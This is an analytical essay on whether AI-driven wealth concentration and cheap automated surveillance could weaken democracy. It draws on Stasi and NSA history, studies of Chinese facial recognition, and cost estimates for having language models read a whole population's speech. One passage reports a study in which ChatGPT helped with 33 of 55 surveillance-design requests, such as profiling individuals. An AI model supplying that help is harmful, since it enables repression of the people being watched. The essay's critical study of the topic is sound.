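In Acemoglu's model, inequality gives an autocracy's majority more reason to revolt and its rich more reason to repress. Houle (2009), in *Inequality and Democracy*, argues that these effects roughly cancel, so inequality has no net effect on whether an autocracy becomes a democracy. In a democracy the majority has no need to revolt, so inequality mainly makes coups more tempting to the rich. Houle's data for 1960–2000 fit this argument, since inequality predicted the breakdown of democracies but not transitions to democracy. Houle measured inequality by capital's share of income in manufacturing, which is close to what automation could raise.

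Other researchers disagree about transitions, partly because they distinguish between kinds of property. In *Empirical Evidence*, a chapter of a book first published in 2003, Boix (2015) argues that equality favours democracy and that mobile assets do too, as in the model of South Africa's transition. AI combines mobile and immobile property, since a trained model can be sent abroad in minutes while a data centre and its power supply stay where they are.

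In *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell and Samuels (2015) found that autocracies with unequal land ownership were less likely to become democracies, while those with unequal incomes were more likely to. In *Inequality and democratization*, they attribute this to the rise of groups that have grown rich without gaining political power and want a say in government because the ruler could take what they own. Wealth can therefore create pressure for democracy, although the newly rich may care more about protecting their property than about equal influence for everyone.

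Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, checked the theories against the history of every regime change between 1980 and 2000 in two standard data sets. Even under a generous definition, pressure from poorer groups helped bring about only 55–58% of transitions to democracy. In the others, foreign governments withdrew aid, rulers fell out with one another, or a ruling party expected to keep its influence after elections. About three in ten transitions took place in the most unequal third of countries, where, according to the theories, the rich should have preferred repression.

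The theories did worse on breakdowns. One of the data sets lists 19:

| What drove the breakdown | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elites resisting redistribution | 4 | Bolivia, 1980: officers seized power after a left-wing election victory |
| A populist promising more redistribution | 3 | Ghana, 1981: Jerry Rawlings took power with support from unions and students |
| Conflicts that were not about redistribution | 12 | Thailand, 1991: an army faction resisted elected politicians' control of military spending |

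In the other data set, elites resisting redistribution account for 8 of 20 breakdowns, which is still a minority. Soldiers often acted on their own behalf. Most of these democracies were also poor, with an average income of $980 a person, and barely democratic to begin with.

Richer democracies have been much less likely to collapse in this way. SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* describes a well-known finding that a democracy will survive indefinitely if average income stays above $6,055 in 1985 dollars, and adds that average income matters more than inequality. This protection applies mainly to coups, since Rau and Stokes found that national wealth gave only uncertain protection against democratic erosion.

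Owners of automated forces may also be able to do more than the historical record suggests, because rich groups that wanted to end democracy have had to rely on generals, who sometimes kept power for themselves. If a government controlled the same forces, a coup against it would be harder.

### Whose preferences become law

Wealthy people have less reason to attack a democracy that gives them what they want. Ansell and Samuels argue that the wealthy usually do well under democracy, because it protects property better than dictatorship does and because they help write its rules. If this argument is right, elections and courts could remain intact despite inequality while the wealthy still decide most policies.

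In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page compared the political influence of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and major interest groups. They used 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th income percentile, whom they called affluent. They also recorded the interest groups' positions and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Middle-income support seemed to matter when considered alone, but its effect fell almost to zero once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups. The government made about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported.

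Critics pointed out that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir had argued in 2015 that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. When two groups' opinions are so similar, it is hard to separate their influence statistically.

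Gilens and Page replied that people can get what they want without having influence. If the government always obeyed the affluent, and the middle class agreed with the affluent nine times out of ten, the middle class would get its way 90% of the time without having any power. Gilens calls this "democracy by coincidence". In earlier work on the same data, he found that policy followed the affluent and not the middle class when the two groups' levels of support differed by at least ten percentage points.

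The reply is logically sound, but a near-even split on 185 disputed proposals is too little evidence for the claim that average citizens have almost no influence. The data also provide little evidence about a ruling group, because a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to the combined income of two teachers near retirement than to a billionaire's.

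The argument about coincidence matters more for the future. Affluent and middle-income Americans both live mainly on wages, which is one reason they agree so often. If AI moved most income to the owners of capital, the two groups would probably disagree more about taxes and public spending, and it would then matter which group had real influence.

### Donations, campaign spending and lobbying

Limits on donations reduce the advantage of the rich without removing it. France and South Korea both ban corporate donations and cap what individuals can give, but the *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that donations in both countries come disproportionately from people with high incomes. The economist Julia Cagé, who studied French tax records for *The Price of Democracy*, found that the top tenth of earners gave more than half of the money donated.

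French tax rules widen the gap between rich and poor donors. A taxpayer who gives a party the maximum of €7,500 can get 66% of it back as a tax reduction, so the gift costs €2,550. Someone too poor to owe income tax gets nothing back, even on a €50 donation. Other taxpayers, including supporters of rival parties, fund the richer donor's subsidy.

The United States has no limit on what a person or company can spend on an election independently of the candidates. Some recent totals, from election filings, lobbying disclosures and the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness, are as follows:

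| Who paid | Approximate amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billionaire families | $2.6 billion | Federal elections of 2024 |
| Elon Musk (included above) | $290 million | Federal elections of 2024 |
| Backers of Leading the Future, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | Electing candidates who favour light regulation of AI |
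| Anthropic | $20 million in early 2026 | Public First Action, a group that favours stricter regulation of AI |
| Meta | $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $3 million each in 2025 | Federal lobbying |

The billionaire families supplied about a sixth of all the money spent on the 2024 federal elections, and this was a small share of their wealth. Musk's $290 million was about 0.1% of his fortune of roughly $260 billion. For an American with the median wealth of $124,000, the same share would be about $140. Half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would more than cover its lobbying for all of 2025. AI companies could therefore spend far more on politics than they do.

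It is less clear what the money buys. Ansell and Samuels report that the financial sector alone spent about $2 billion on lobbying and federal campaigns in 2015–16, and cite estimates that such spending returns many times its cost. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They argued that companies would give much more if a dollar of donations bought many dollars of favours, and found that donations seemed to have little effect on how legislators voted.

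Heavy spending can also fail to win an election. Musk and groups linked to him spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election in 2025, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. Rich donors also oppose each other, as the two AI campaign groups do. But on questions where the AI companies agree, such as keeping their own taxes low, their opponents may have no comparably rich donor. Timcke (2025) argues in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* that capitalists can outbid ordinary people for influence over politicians and the media. The lobbying evidence fits this claim better for technical rules that few voters follow than for issues that decide elections.

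### Rulers who create and destroy fortunes

Wealth and power can go together because rulers make their friends rich. In Russia, influence has run in both directions. In the mid-1990s a few bankers lent the government money against shares in oil and metal companies, and kept the shares when it did not repay. They also helped to finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and for a few years they seemed to control the state.

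Vladimir Putin reversed this after becoming president in 2000. He let leading businessmen keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the richest man in Russia, continued to fund opposition parties. Police arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison while the state oil company Rosneft acquired the main part of his company, Yukos. Arkady Rotenberg, Putin's former judo partner, became a billionaire with the help of large state contracts.

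After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions cost the remaining owners tens of billions of dollars, but the owners did not change the policy. The banker Oleg Tinkov, who condemned the war, said he had to sell his stake in his bank for about 3% of its true value. The richest Russians hold a very large share of the country's wealth, but they keep much of it only with the ruler's permission.

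The Chinese government restrained Jack Ma without taking everything he owned. Ma founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company. In October 2020 he publicly accused Chinese regulators of stifling innovation. Days later they stopped Ant's initial public offering, which would have raised about $34 billion, more than any before it. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, reducing his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%.

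These cases support Ansell and Samuels's view that owners have good reasons to prefer democracy, but they also show how hard it can be for owners to get its protections. Khodorkovsky and Ma had money, staff and admirers, but neither could stop officials who controlled the police and the courts. An AI company in such a country would be in the same position. The government could let the company's founders grow rich for years, then take it over once its systems became useful for ruling.

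But even a strong government may hesitate if it needs entrepreneurs. Private investment in China weakened after the campaign against technology companies, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders to a televised meeting meant to restore their confidence. A state with AI that could found and run companies would have less reason to reassure business leaders.

In Georgia, an owner did take control. Bidzina Ivanishvili made a fortune in Russia that was worth more than a third of Georgia's annual GDP when he entered politics. The party he founded won the 2012 election and has governed ever since. He was prime minister for only about a year, but many observers consider him the country's real ruler. No American fortune is close to that large relative to the economy. Ivanishvili's party gained command of the police by winning an election, whereas Khodorkovsky and Ma faced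 governments that already commanded the police.

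## Cost comparisons between human and AI surveillance

A ruler who commands the police still has to find out who is organising against the government. Until recently, this took so much labour that no state could watch everyone closely. AI can now do much of the listening and reading, but police still have to make the arrests.

### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany probably came closest to watching everyone. Gieseke writes in *The History of the Stasi* that by the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, was the largest in the world relative to population. BStU, the archive that took over the Stasi's files, counts 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informants, which together make one for every 57 people in a country of 16 million. The informant figure comes from the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the previous estimate was 174,000, which gives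 one for every 60 people.

Many Stasi employees and informants did not watch anyone. In a chapter of *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), the historian Gary Bruce examined Perleberg, a rural district of about 90,000 people, where 24 of the 53 full-time employees worked on surveillance and most of the rest were clerks or guards. Across the country, nearly 40% of informants either lent their homes for secret meetings or reported only in general terms on the public mood. If Perleberg was typical, roughly 150,000 people carried out surveillance, or about one for every hundred inhabitants. This estimate is rough because one rural office may not resemble the Berlin headquarters. It also leaves out the landlords, school heads and factory managers who passed on tips without being registered informants. Their tips, together with opened mail, led to at least 40% of Perleberg's monitoring operations.

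Informants also took up officers' time. Perleberg's officers held 2,787 meetings with them in 1987, more than two a week for each officer. The informants wrote over 5,000 reports that year, or only one for every 18 residents.

Telephone tapping had the same problem. *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*, Schmole's history of the Stasi's wiretapping department, describes how staff in the 1960s listened through headphones and took notes by hand. Tape recorders later let them listen at a more convenient time, but somebody still had to listen. On one day in October 1978, a unit recorded 783 calls on fourteen lines between East and West Berlin and got 33 useful pieces of information from them. In the Leipzig region, staff monitored 248,325 calls in the first nine months of 1989 and transcribed 6% of them.

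By then the Stasi could tap nearly 20,000 lines at once in East Berlin alone. If each line carried an hour of talk a day, there would have been nearly 20,000 hours to listen to. The Stasi's wiretapping department had about 1,000 staff nationwide, many of them technicians. Even if all of them had listened for eight hours a day, they would have covered only about 8,000 hours. According to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek, the department already had too few people and too little equipment to carry out its domestic orders in the early 1980s.

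In another chapter of *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, Gieseke therefore calls the idea of "total penetration" misleading. Workers could usually grumble about wages and prices without punishment. In the village of Dabel, the Stasi had 46 informants but failed for years to find out who had painted hostile graffiti. Yet nearly everyone in East Germany took into account the possibility of opened letters, hidden microphones and informants. Incomplete surveillance was enough to make people careful, much as in Orwell's novel.

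### More data than analysts

The United States later faced the same limit, despite having far better technology. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, greatly expanded its collection after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Intercept's *Drowning in Information* (2016), based on leaked internal newsletters, reports that by 2004 the agency held 85 billion records of phone and online calls and was adding 125 million a day. But only half of its more than 2,300 language assignments had qualified staff. Most of its linguists came from the military, and only a quarter of these military linguists could follow unscripted conversation well enough for the work.

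The gap persisted as collection grew. In documents published by The Intercept (2015), an NSA official expected a terabyte of new data every second by the end of 2011. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, warned in a slide that an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up, but that three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use". The NSA's 2013 figures, reported in *NSA memo says the agency monitors 1.6 percent of all internet traffic*, imply that it selected about four millionths of the world's internet traffic for review.

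Bulk collection was still useful. Records of who called whom let analysts trace a suspect's contacts without listening to the calls, and the NSA said this had helped capture two senior members of al-Qaeda. However, the method starts from a person the agency already suspects.

Automatic transcription helped with the calls. "There weren't enough ears," the former NSA employee Thomas Drake said in an article republished by ZNetwork as *The Computers Are Listening*. He said even imperfect transcripts were valuable because analysts could search them. But searches found only the words analysts thought to look for, and a person still had to interpret the results.

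### What AI changes at each stage

An AI surveillance system has to do several different jobs, and language models have helped with some much more than others.

| Stage | What machine learning changed | What language models added |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Cameras and microphones can save only the moments that contain a person or a voice | People now type private thoughts into chatbots, which creates a new kind of record |
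| Linking records to a person | Software estimates whether records with different spellings or addresses belong to the same person | Clues in ordinary writing, such as "my sister's bakery", can help to identify the writer |
| Recognising faces and speech | Software compares a face with millions of photographs and turns speech into text | Context helps to correct mistakes in transcripts and to translate slang |
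| Interpreting text | Programs sort messages by topic or tone after people have labelled thousands of examples | A model follows plain instructions, copes with many hints and jokes, and summarises a year of messages |
| Ranking people for attention | Programs score people by their resemblance to past cases | A model can weigh evidence that fits no standard form and write out reasons for an officer to check |
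| Acting | Software can block a payment or alert a patrol automatically | A model can write a personal warning or question somebody at length |

Voice recognition had improved greatly before language models. The Stasi kept recordings of about 2,000 opponents' voices, and its staff classified them by features such as dialect and tone. Modern software can compare a voice with millions of recordings.

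Language models made the biggest difference to interpretation, the work for which the NSA lacked linguists. If someone writes, "Bring the cake on Saturday, and wear good shoes," a search for "protest" won't find the message. A language model also given the sender's messages about police shifts and a city square might interpret "cake" as a banner. It might also be wrong, because the message could be about a real cake and a hike.

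Mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. If linking, recognition and interpretation are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. A fluent written explanation can hide that the system has confused two people with the same name.

Language models can also help build surveillance systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) found that ChatGPT gave usable guidance in response to 33 of 55 direct requests about surveillance topics such as system design and profiling individuals. One request, for live face recognition on 500 camera feeds, looked like ordinary engineering work. Large security agencies already employ people who know how to do this, so the help matters more to smaller or poorer governments.

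Acting on the information collected has changed least. In 1989 the Leipzig wiretappers were on course to monitor nearly twice as many calls as in 1985. On 9 October that year about 70,000 people marched through the city, and the security forces did not stop them. More information would not have helped a government whose forces were unwilling to use violence on that scale.

### The price of reading everyone's words

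In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that cost was the Stasi's main limitation and that AI could let a state assign an agent to monitor every citizen. Current prices support this, at least for reading text.

In a 2007 study, the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues recorded university students and found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. That is 5.84 million words a year, or roughly 7.7 million tokens, the word pieces that language models process. OpenAI lists its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. If the model writes one token of notes for every twenty it reads, a year of one person's speech costs:

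- reading: 7.7 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $0.77
- writing: 0.385 million tokens × $0.50 per million = $0.19

The total is $0.96 a person, or about $15 million for 16 million people. OpenAI's larger models cost more:

| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | One person for a year | 16 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.96 | $15 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $19 | $308 million |
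| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $96 | $1.5 billion |

The annual bill for each of the Stasi's full-time employees is $169 with Luna and about $17,000 with Astra. Even the higher figure is less than a police officer's salary in most rich countries.

Human listeners could not have done this work at any price. At 150 words a minute, one person's 16,000 words a day take 107 minutes to hear. Listening to everyone would take 28 million hours a day, which would require 3.6 million people working eight-hour shifts without a day off. That is 39 times the Stasi's full-time staff and more than a fifth of East Germany's population.

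The price is also falling quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Less than two months later it released GPT-6 Luna at half that price, as Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. Reading the country's speech would have cost about $120 million a year before the July cut and would now cost $12 million. OpenAI also charges half the standard price for bulk processing that can wait, on models such as Astra.

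A government could have Luna read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% of people to Astra, which would double the total cost to about $31 million. If Luna reread the previous week's speech every day for context, reading would cost about $6 a person, or $100 million in all.

An autocracy is unlikely to send its citizens' conversations to an American company, and OpenAI could refuse the business. A government would more likely run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the published price is only a guide to what the computing costs.

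### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that speech has already been turned into text, and transcribing it could cost more than interpreting it. Each person talks for about 650 hours a year. At the 36 cents an hour OpenAI charged when it began selling transcription to developers in 2023, that comes to $234 a person, or $3.7 billion for the country. Free speech-recognition models can make transcription far cheaper, but even at one cent an hour it would cost $104 million, nearly seven times what Luna would cost.

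Microphones also have to be where people talk. East Germany had 1.3 million unfilled applications for a telephone, and people waited ten years or more, so the Stasi could not tap phones in most homes. Today most adults carry a phone with a microphone and pay for it themselves. A state would still need to control the phone's software to record everything the microphone picks up, and people can leave their phones at home.

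Storing transcripts of speech is a minor expense. A year of one person's words takes up about 35 megabytes, so the entire country's would fit on about thirty large hard drives. A million cameras recording video at one megabit a second would produce 11 petabytes a day, nearly twenty times as much data as a year of the whole country's transcripts.

Encryption is a more serious obstacle. Messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. A language model can't interpret encrypted messages that an agency copies in transit. To read them, the agency has to break into a phone, recruit one of the people in the conversation or force the company to change its software.

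Enforcement could cost more than everything else, because AI can cheaply monitor what people say, but the state still needs people to question suspects, search homes and guard prisons. If a state with automated surveillance employed even 20,000 officers for this work at $40,000 each, it would spend $800 million a year, more than fifty times the Luna bill.

Page points out that cheap monitoring could also help citizens. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. This only partly balances the state's advantage, because Rosie depends on records that the government publishes, while a police force can often demand records that people want to keep private.

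### Why an accurate system mostly flags innocent people

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is organising opposition to the government. A system catches 99% of these organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a country of 16 million, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 1,584 | 16 | 1,600 |
| Everyone else | 159,984 | 15,838,416 | 15,998,400 |
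| Total | 161,568 | 15,838,432 | 16,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the people flagged are organisers, even though the system is right about 99% of organisers and 99% of innocent people. There are so many more innocent people that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber all the organisers. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

Police could not fairly act on the system's flags alone. If they arrested everyone flagged, about 99 in 100 arrests would be wrong. A court that required good reason to suspect each person could not accept a flag as evidence.

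Further checks can reduce the problem. If a second test had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 1,570 organisers and 1,600 innocent people, so about half of those still flagged would be organisers. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because Luna and Astra would read the same words and would both flag a novelist researching a book about a revolution. A useful second test needs different evidence, such as a search or an interview, which would require some of the labour that AI saved.

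The number of innocent people flagged also depends on how often the system makes a decision. If the 1% error rate applies to a single yearly review, the system flags 160,000 innocent people a year. If it decides every day with the same error rate, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will flag about 97% of innocent people at least once a year.

A large secret police could handle 161,568 people a year. If an officer spent a week on each, the work would occupy about 3,500 officers for a year, less than 4% of the Stasi's full-time staff. The Stasi also tolerated poor leads. According to Bruce, it once spent a year investigating a cleaner as a possible Western spy because a 70-year-old man had denounced her after she refused to sleep with him.

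A ruler who wants general fear may not mind false alarms. The deterrent is the amount by which organising raises a person's risk of punishment. If the police punish everyone the system flags, organising raises that risk from 1% to 99%, or 98 percentage points. If the system wrongly flagged 20% of innocent people, an error rate no fair court could tolerate, it would accuse 3.2 million of them, but organising would still raise the risk by 79 points, so most of the deterrent would remain. False alarms may even frighten people into avoiding anything that looks like organising, though whether such fear reduces dissent in practice is a separate question.

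A ruler who punishes useful people by mistake harms the economy. Gieseke writes that the Stasi weakened innovation in East German industry by intervening against engineers and managers who had private contacts in the West. If automated factories and laboratories replaced such workers, a ruler would lose less from these mistakes and have less reason to be careful about whom the police punish.

Evasion is a bigger problem for the ruler than false alarms. If organisers learned to avoid microphones and the system caught 20% of them, organising would raise the risk of punishment by only 19 percentage points. Disciplined groups can evade surveillance. After Colombian guerrillas captured three American contractors in 2003, the guerrillas' leaders ordered members to stop mentioning the hostages directly in communications. The Intercept reports that a year later the NSA and hundreds of other US government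 personnel still could not pinpoint the hostages. Colombian commandos freed them in 2008.

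## Natural experiments on whether surveillance reduces dissent

Cheap surveillance helps a ruler only if it reduces opposition, and simply comparing places cannot show whether it does. Police buy more cameras where people protest more, so the most watched cities may have the most protests even if the cameras work. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside factor, such as the weather or the position of a border, lets them separate cause from correlation. Most of the recent evidence comes from China.

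### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records. The first lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. The second contains nearly 3 million government contracts, including those in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The third lists the software that 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms registered with the government.

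The study compares prefectures (city-sized administrative areas) from one quarter to the next. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread around their average), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra events. Purchases rose much more in the quarter after unrest than in the quarter before it, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

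A factory closure could still affect both unrest and police purchases, by bringing workers onto the streets and changing the local budget. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this. Suppose protests are planned in several Chinese cities on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps people at home in one of them. The storm has nothing to do with the police budget, so if that city's police later buy less facial recognition than the others, the difference in unrest is the likely reason. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of 18 weather measurements, and of unrest elsewhere in China, that best predicted local unrest. When they used only this predicted part of unrest, their estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

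The higher figure is less reliable than it looks. The procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 different divisions was 0.24. Weather also predicted unrest poorly by itself and helped mainly in combination with protests elsewhere, so a national controversy that angered some cities more than others could have influenced the result. Unrest probably does lead police to buy facial recognition, but the simpler estimate of 0.20 is a better guide to the size of the effect.

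Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI reduces a government's need for guard labour. The reduction was in hiring, and existing officers still had to make the arrests.

### How much unrest the technology prevented

Security agencies buy more facial recognition after unrest, so comparing protest numbers across places would not show whether the technology reduces protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it where agencies had already bought more AI. The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to it.

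| What local security agencies had already bought | Rise in unrest |
|---|---|
| An average amount of facial recognition | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation more facial recognition | 0.69 |
| An average combination of facial recognition and cameras | 0.91 |
| One standard deviation more of the combination | 0.34 |

More facial recognition reduced the effect of weather on unrest by a quarter. The paper reports a reduction of half for facial recognition combined with cameras, though its coefficients imply 62%. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so modern or well-run local government does not seem to explain the result.

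The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about half, and in two of the four versions of the calculation the estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In average weather, extra facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest (less than 0.01 standard deviations). The technology seems to have prevented surges of unrest rather than lowered its usual level. The true effect may be larger than estimated, because places that would otherwise have had above-average unrest buy more of the technology.

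Unlike the weather, police purchases of facial recognition were not close to random. A police chief who buys the technology may also recruit informants or ban gatherings, and the effects of those measures would then be attributed to the technology. Beraja and colleagues found that the result hardly changed when they accounted for police hiring, and that neither past unrest nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained it. These checks make the obvious alternatives less likely but cannot rule out the effects of measures that nobody recorded.

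### Firms that gain from police contracts

Repression also helped the firms that supplied the police. Firms that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts give firms access to government data, such as street video, that they can use to train other products. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose business as a result.

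This differs from East Germany, where the Stasi held back innovation by harassing engineers. In China, the state's spending on control funds better technology, which can then improve control. Beraja and colleagues call the result an "AI-tocracy", a regime that AI strengthens and that keeps AI advancing. But a count of registered products is a rough measure of innovation, since a minor program can count as much as an important one. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its progress in AI comes mainly from repression.

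### Problems with the data

GDELT records what journalists report, which may not match what happens. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally left local unrest alone, and they found similar numbers of events in reports from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Their results were also similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary censorship doesn't explain the results, but police who can identify a protester can also identify the person filming the protest. If fewer people dared to send out videos, reported unrest would fall even if the number of protests did not.

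The paper also reports a total of 9,267 events, but its average of 2.4 events per prefecture in each quarter implies nearly 20,000, about twice as many. The standard deviation, 18.5, is much larger than the average, so a few places must have had far more unrest than the rest and could strongly influence the results.

Purchases are an imperfect measure of use. A department might buy a system and never connect it to its cameras. The list of firms includes camera makers such as Hikvision, so some "AI" contracts may have been for ordinary equipment. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller.

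The study's data end in 2020, before governments could use language models to read messages. It therefore provides evidence about identifying faces in public places, but almost none about the automated reading of private conversations. Reading conversations could be more powerful because it might reveal a protest while people were still planning it.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, comes close to a replication with much larger data. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from across China, and compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched places, cameras reduced protests within 200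 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

This is an association, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways. Even so, two studies that measured surveillance differently both found that cameras do little until software can identify the people in the pictures. In China, finding the organisers early seems to matter more than making everyone aware that they may be watched, as Orwell's telescreen does.

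### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

If police use surveillance mainly to find organisers, it should lead to more political arrests. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) also expected surveillance to reduce welfare spending. A dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep the second group content by providing benefits to everyone. Once the police can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper than providing those benefits.

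Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police system that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase connected population records with identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a person on the watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the local police received an alert and could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves that ended in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu compared how counties changed after getting the system with how other counties changed over the same years.

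Counties that completed the first phase early spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. In the pilot counties, the number of new political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year. Xu describes this as almost doubling, because the average was only 0.13. Across 660 counties, the increase amounts to about 60 more people a year, in a database that records about 380 a year for all of China. The increase remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where policing is much more intensive.

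Welfare spending continued to grow, but more slowly. By 2007 the average county with a completed system was spending about 31 million yuan a year less on welfare than it otherwise would have, and about 29 million more on security. Agriculture also received less. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so the police budget alone cannot explain the shortfall. This counts against the more comfortable version of the Big Brother scenario, in which rulers pay people to stay quiet, because rulers who have better information about who is dangerous have less reason to pay everyone else.

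The evidence from the first phase is weaker than that from the second. Xu treated about 40 prefectures as early finishers because their police had won a ministry award for excellent work on the project. Energetic police with strong political support might have received bigger budgets anyway, although spending in the two groups had followed similar trends until then. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first phase.

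More arrests do not necessarily mean less dissent. By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

According to a 2022 Rutgers talk announcement, Xu found that both digital surveillance and human informants discourage people from taking part in politics. Part of the evidence came from a natural experiment created by the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin. Xu argued that digital surveillance can spread quickly because it intrudes less on people's lives and so provokes less resistance.

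In *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) found that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, partly because they monitor themselves and one another. The effect fades as people get used to being watched and learn how rarely they are punished. To sustain it, a government would have to keep punishing people, which is the part of the process that AI has done least to make easier.

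### The lasting effects of Stasi informants

The longest-running evidence concerns human informants. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares neighbouring counties on either side of the Stasi's regional borders. These counties could have similar people and economies but different numbers of informants, because the Stasi's regional branches recruited at different rates. After reunification in 1990, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less.

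An earlier version of the paper, Lichter and colleagues (2016), also reported less social activity, fewer self-employed people, higher unemployment and more people moving away. These differences lasted through the 1990s and 2000s, after the Stasi had closed.

The study did not measure protest under the East German government, so its evidence about dissent is indirect. Organising a protest requires people to trust each other, so surveillance that destroys trust should make protest harder. But much of the damage probably came from learning that a friend or colleague had been an informant, which would not happen with a camera or a language model. AI surveillance might therefore do less harm to trust and to the economy, and a ruler would then have less to lose by using it.

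### Self-censorship after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed how much internet and telephone data the agency was collecting. The surveillance did not suddenly change, but millions of people learned about it within a few days. This makes the disclosures a useful test of whether awareness of surveillance changes behaviour.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, fell by roughly 20–30%. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined 282 Google search terms in eleven countries and found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

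The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism before the disclosures, and that interest may have been falling anyway. This problem affects the search study less because it covered many other subjects and compared sensitive terms with harmless ones.

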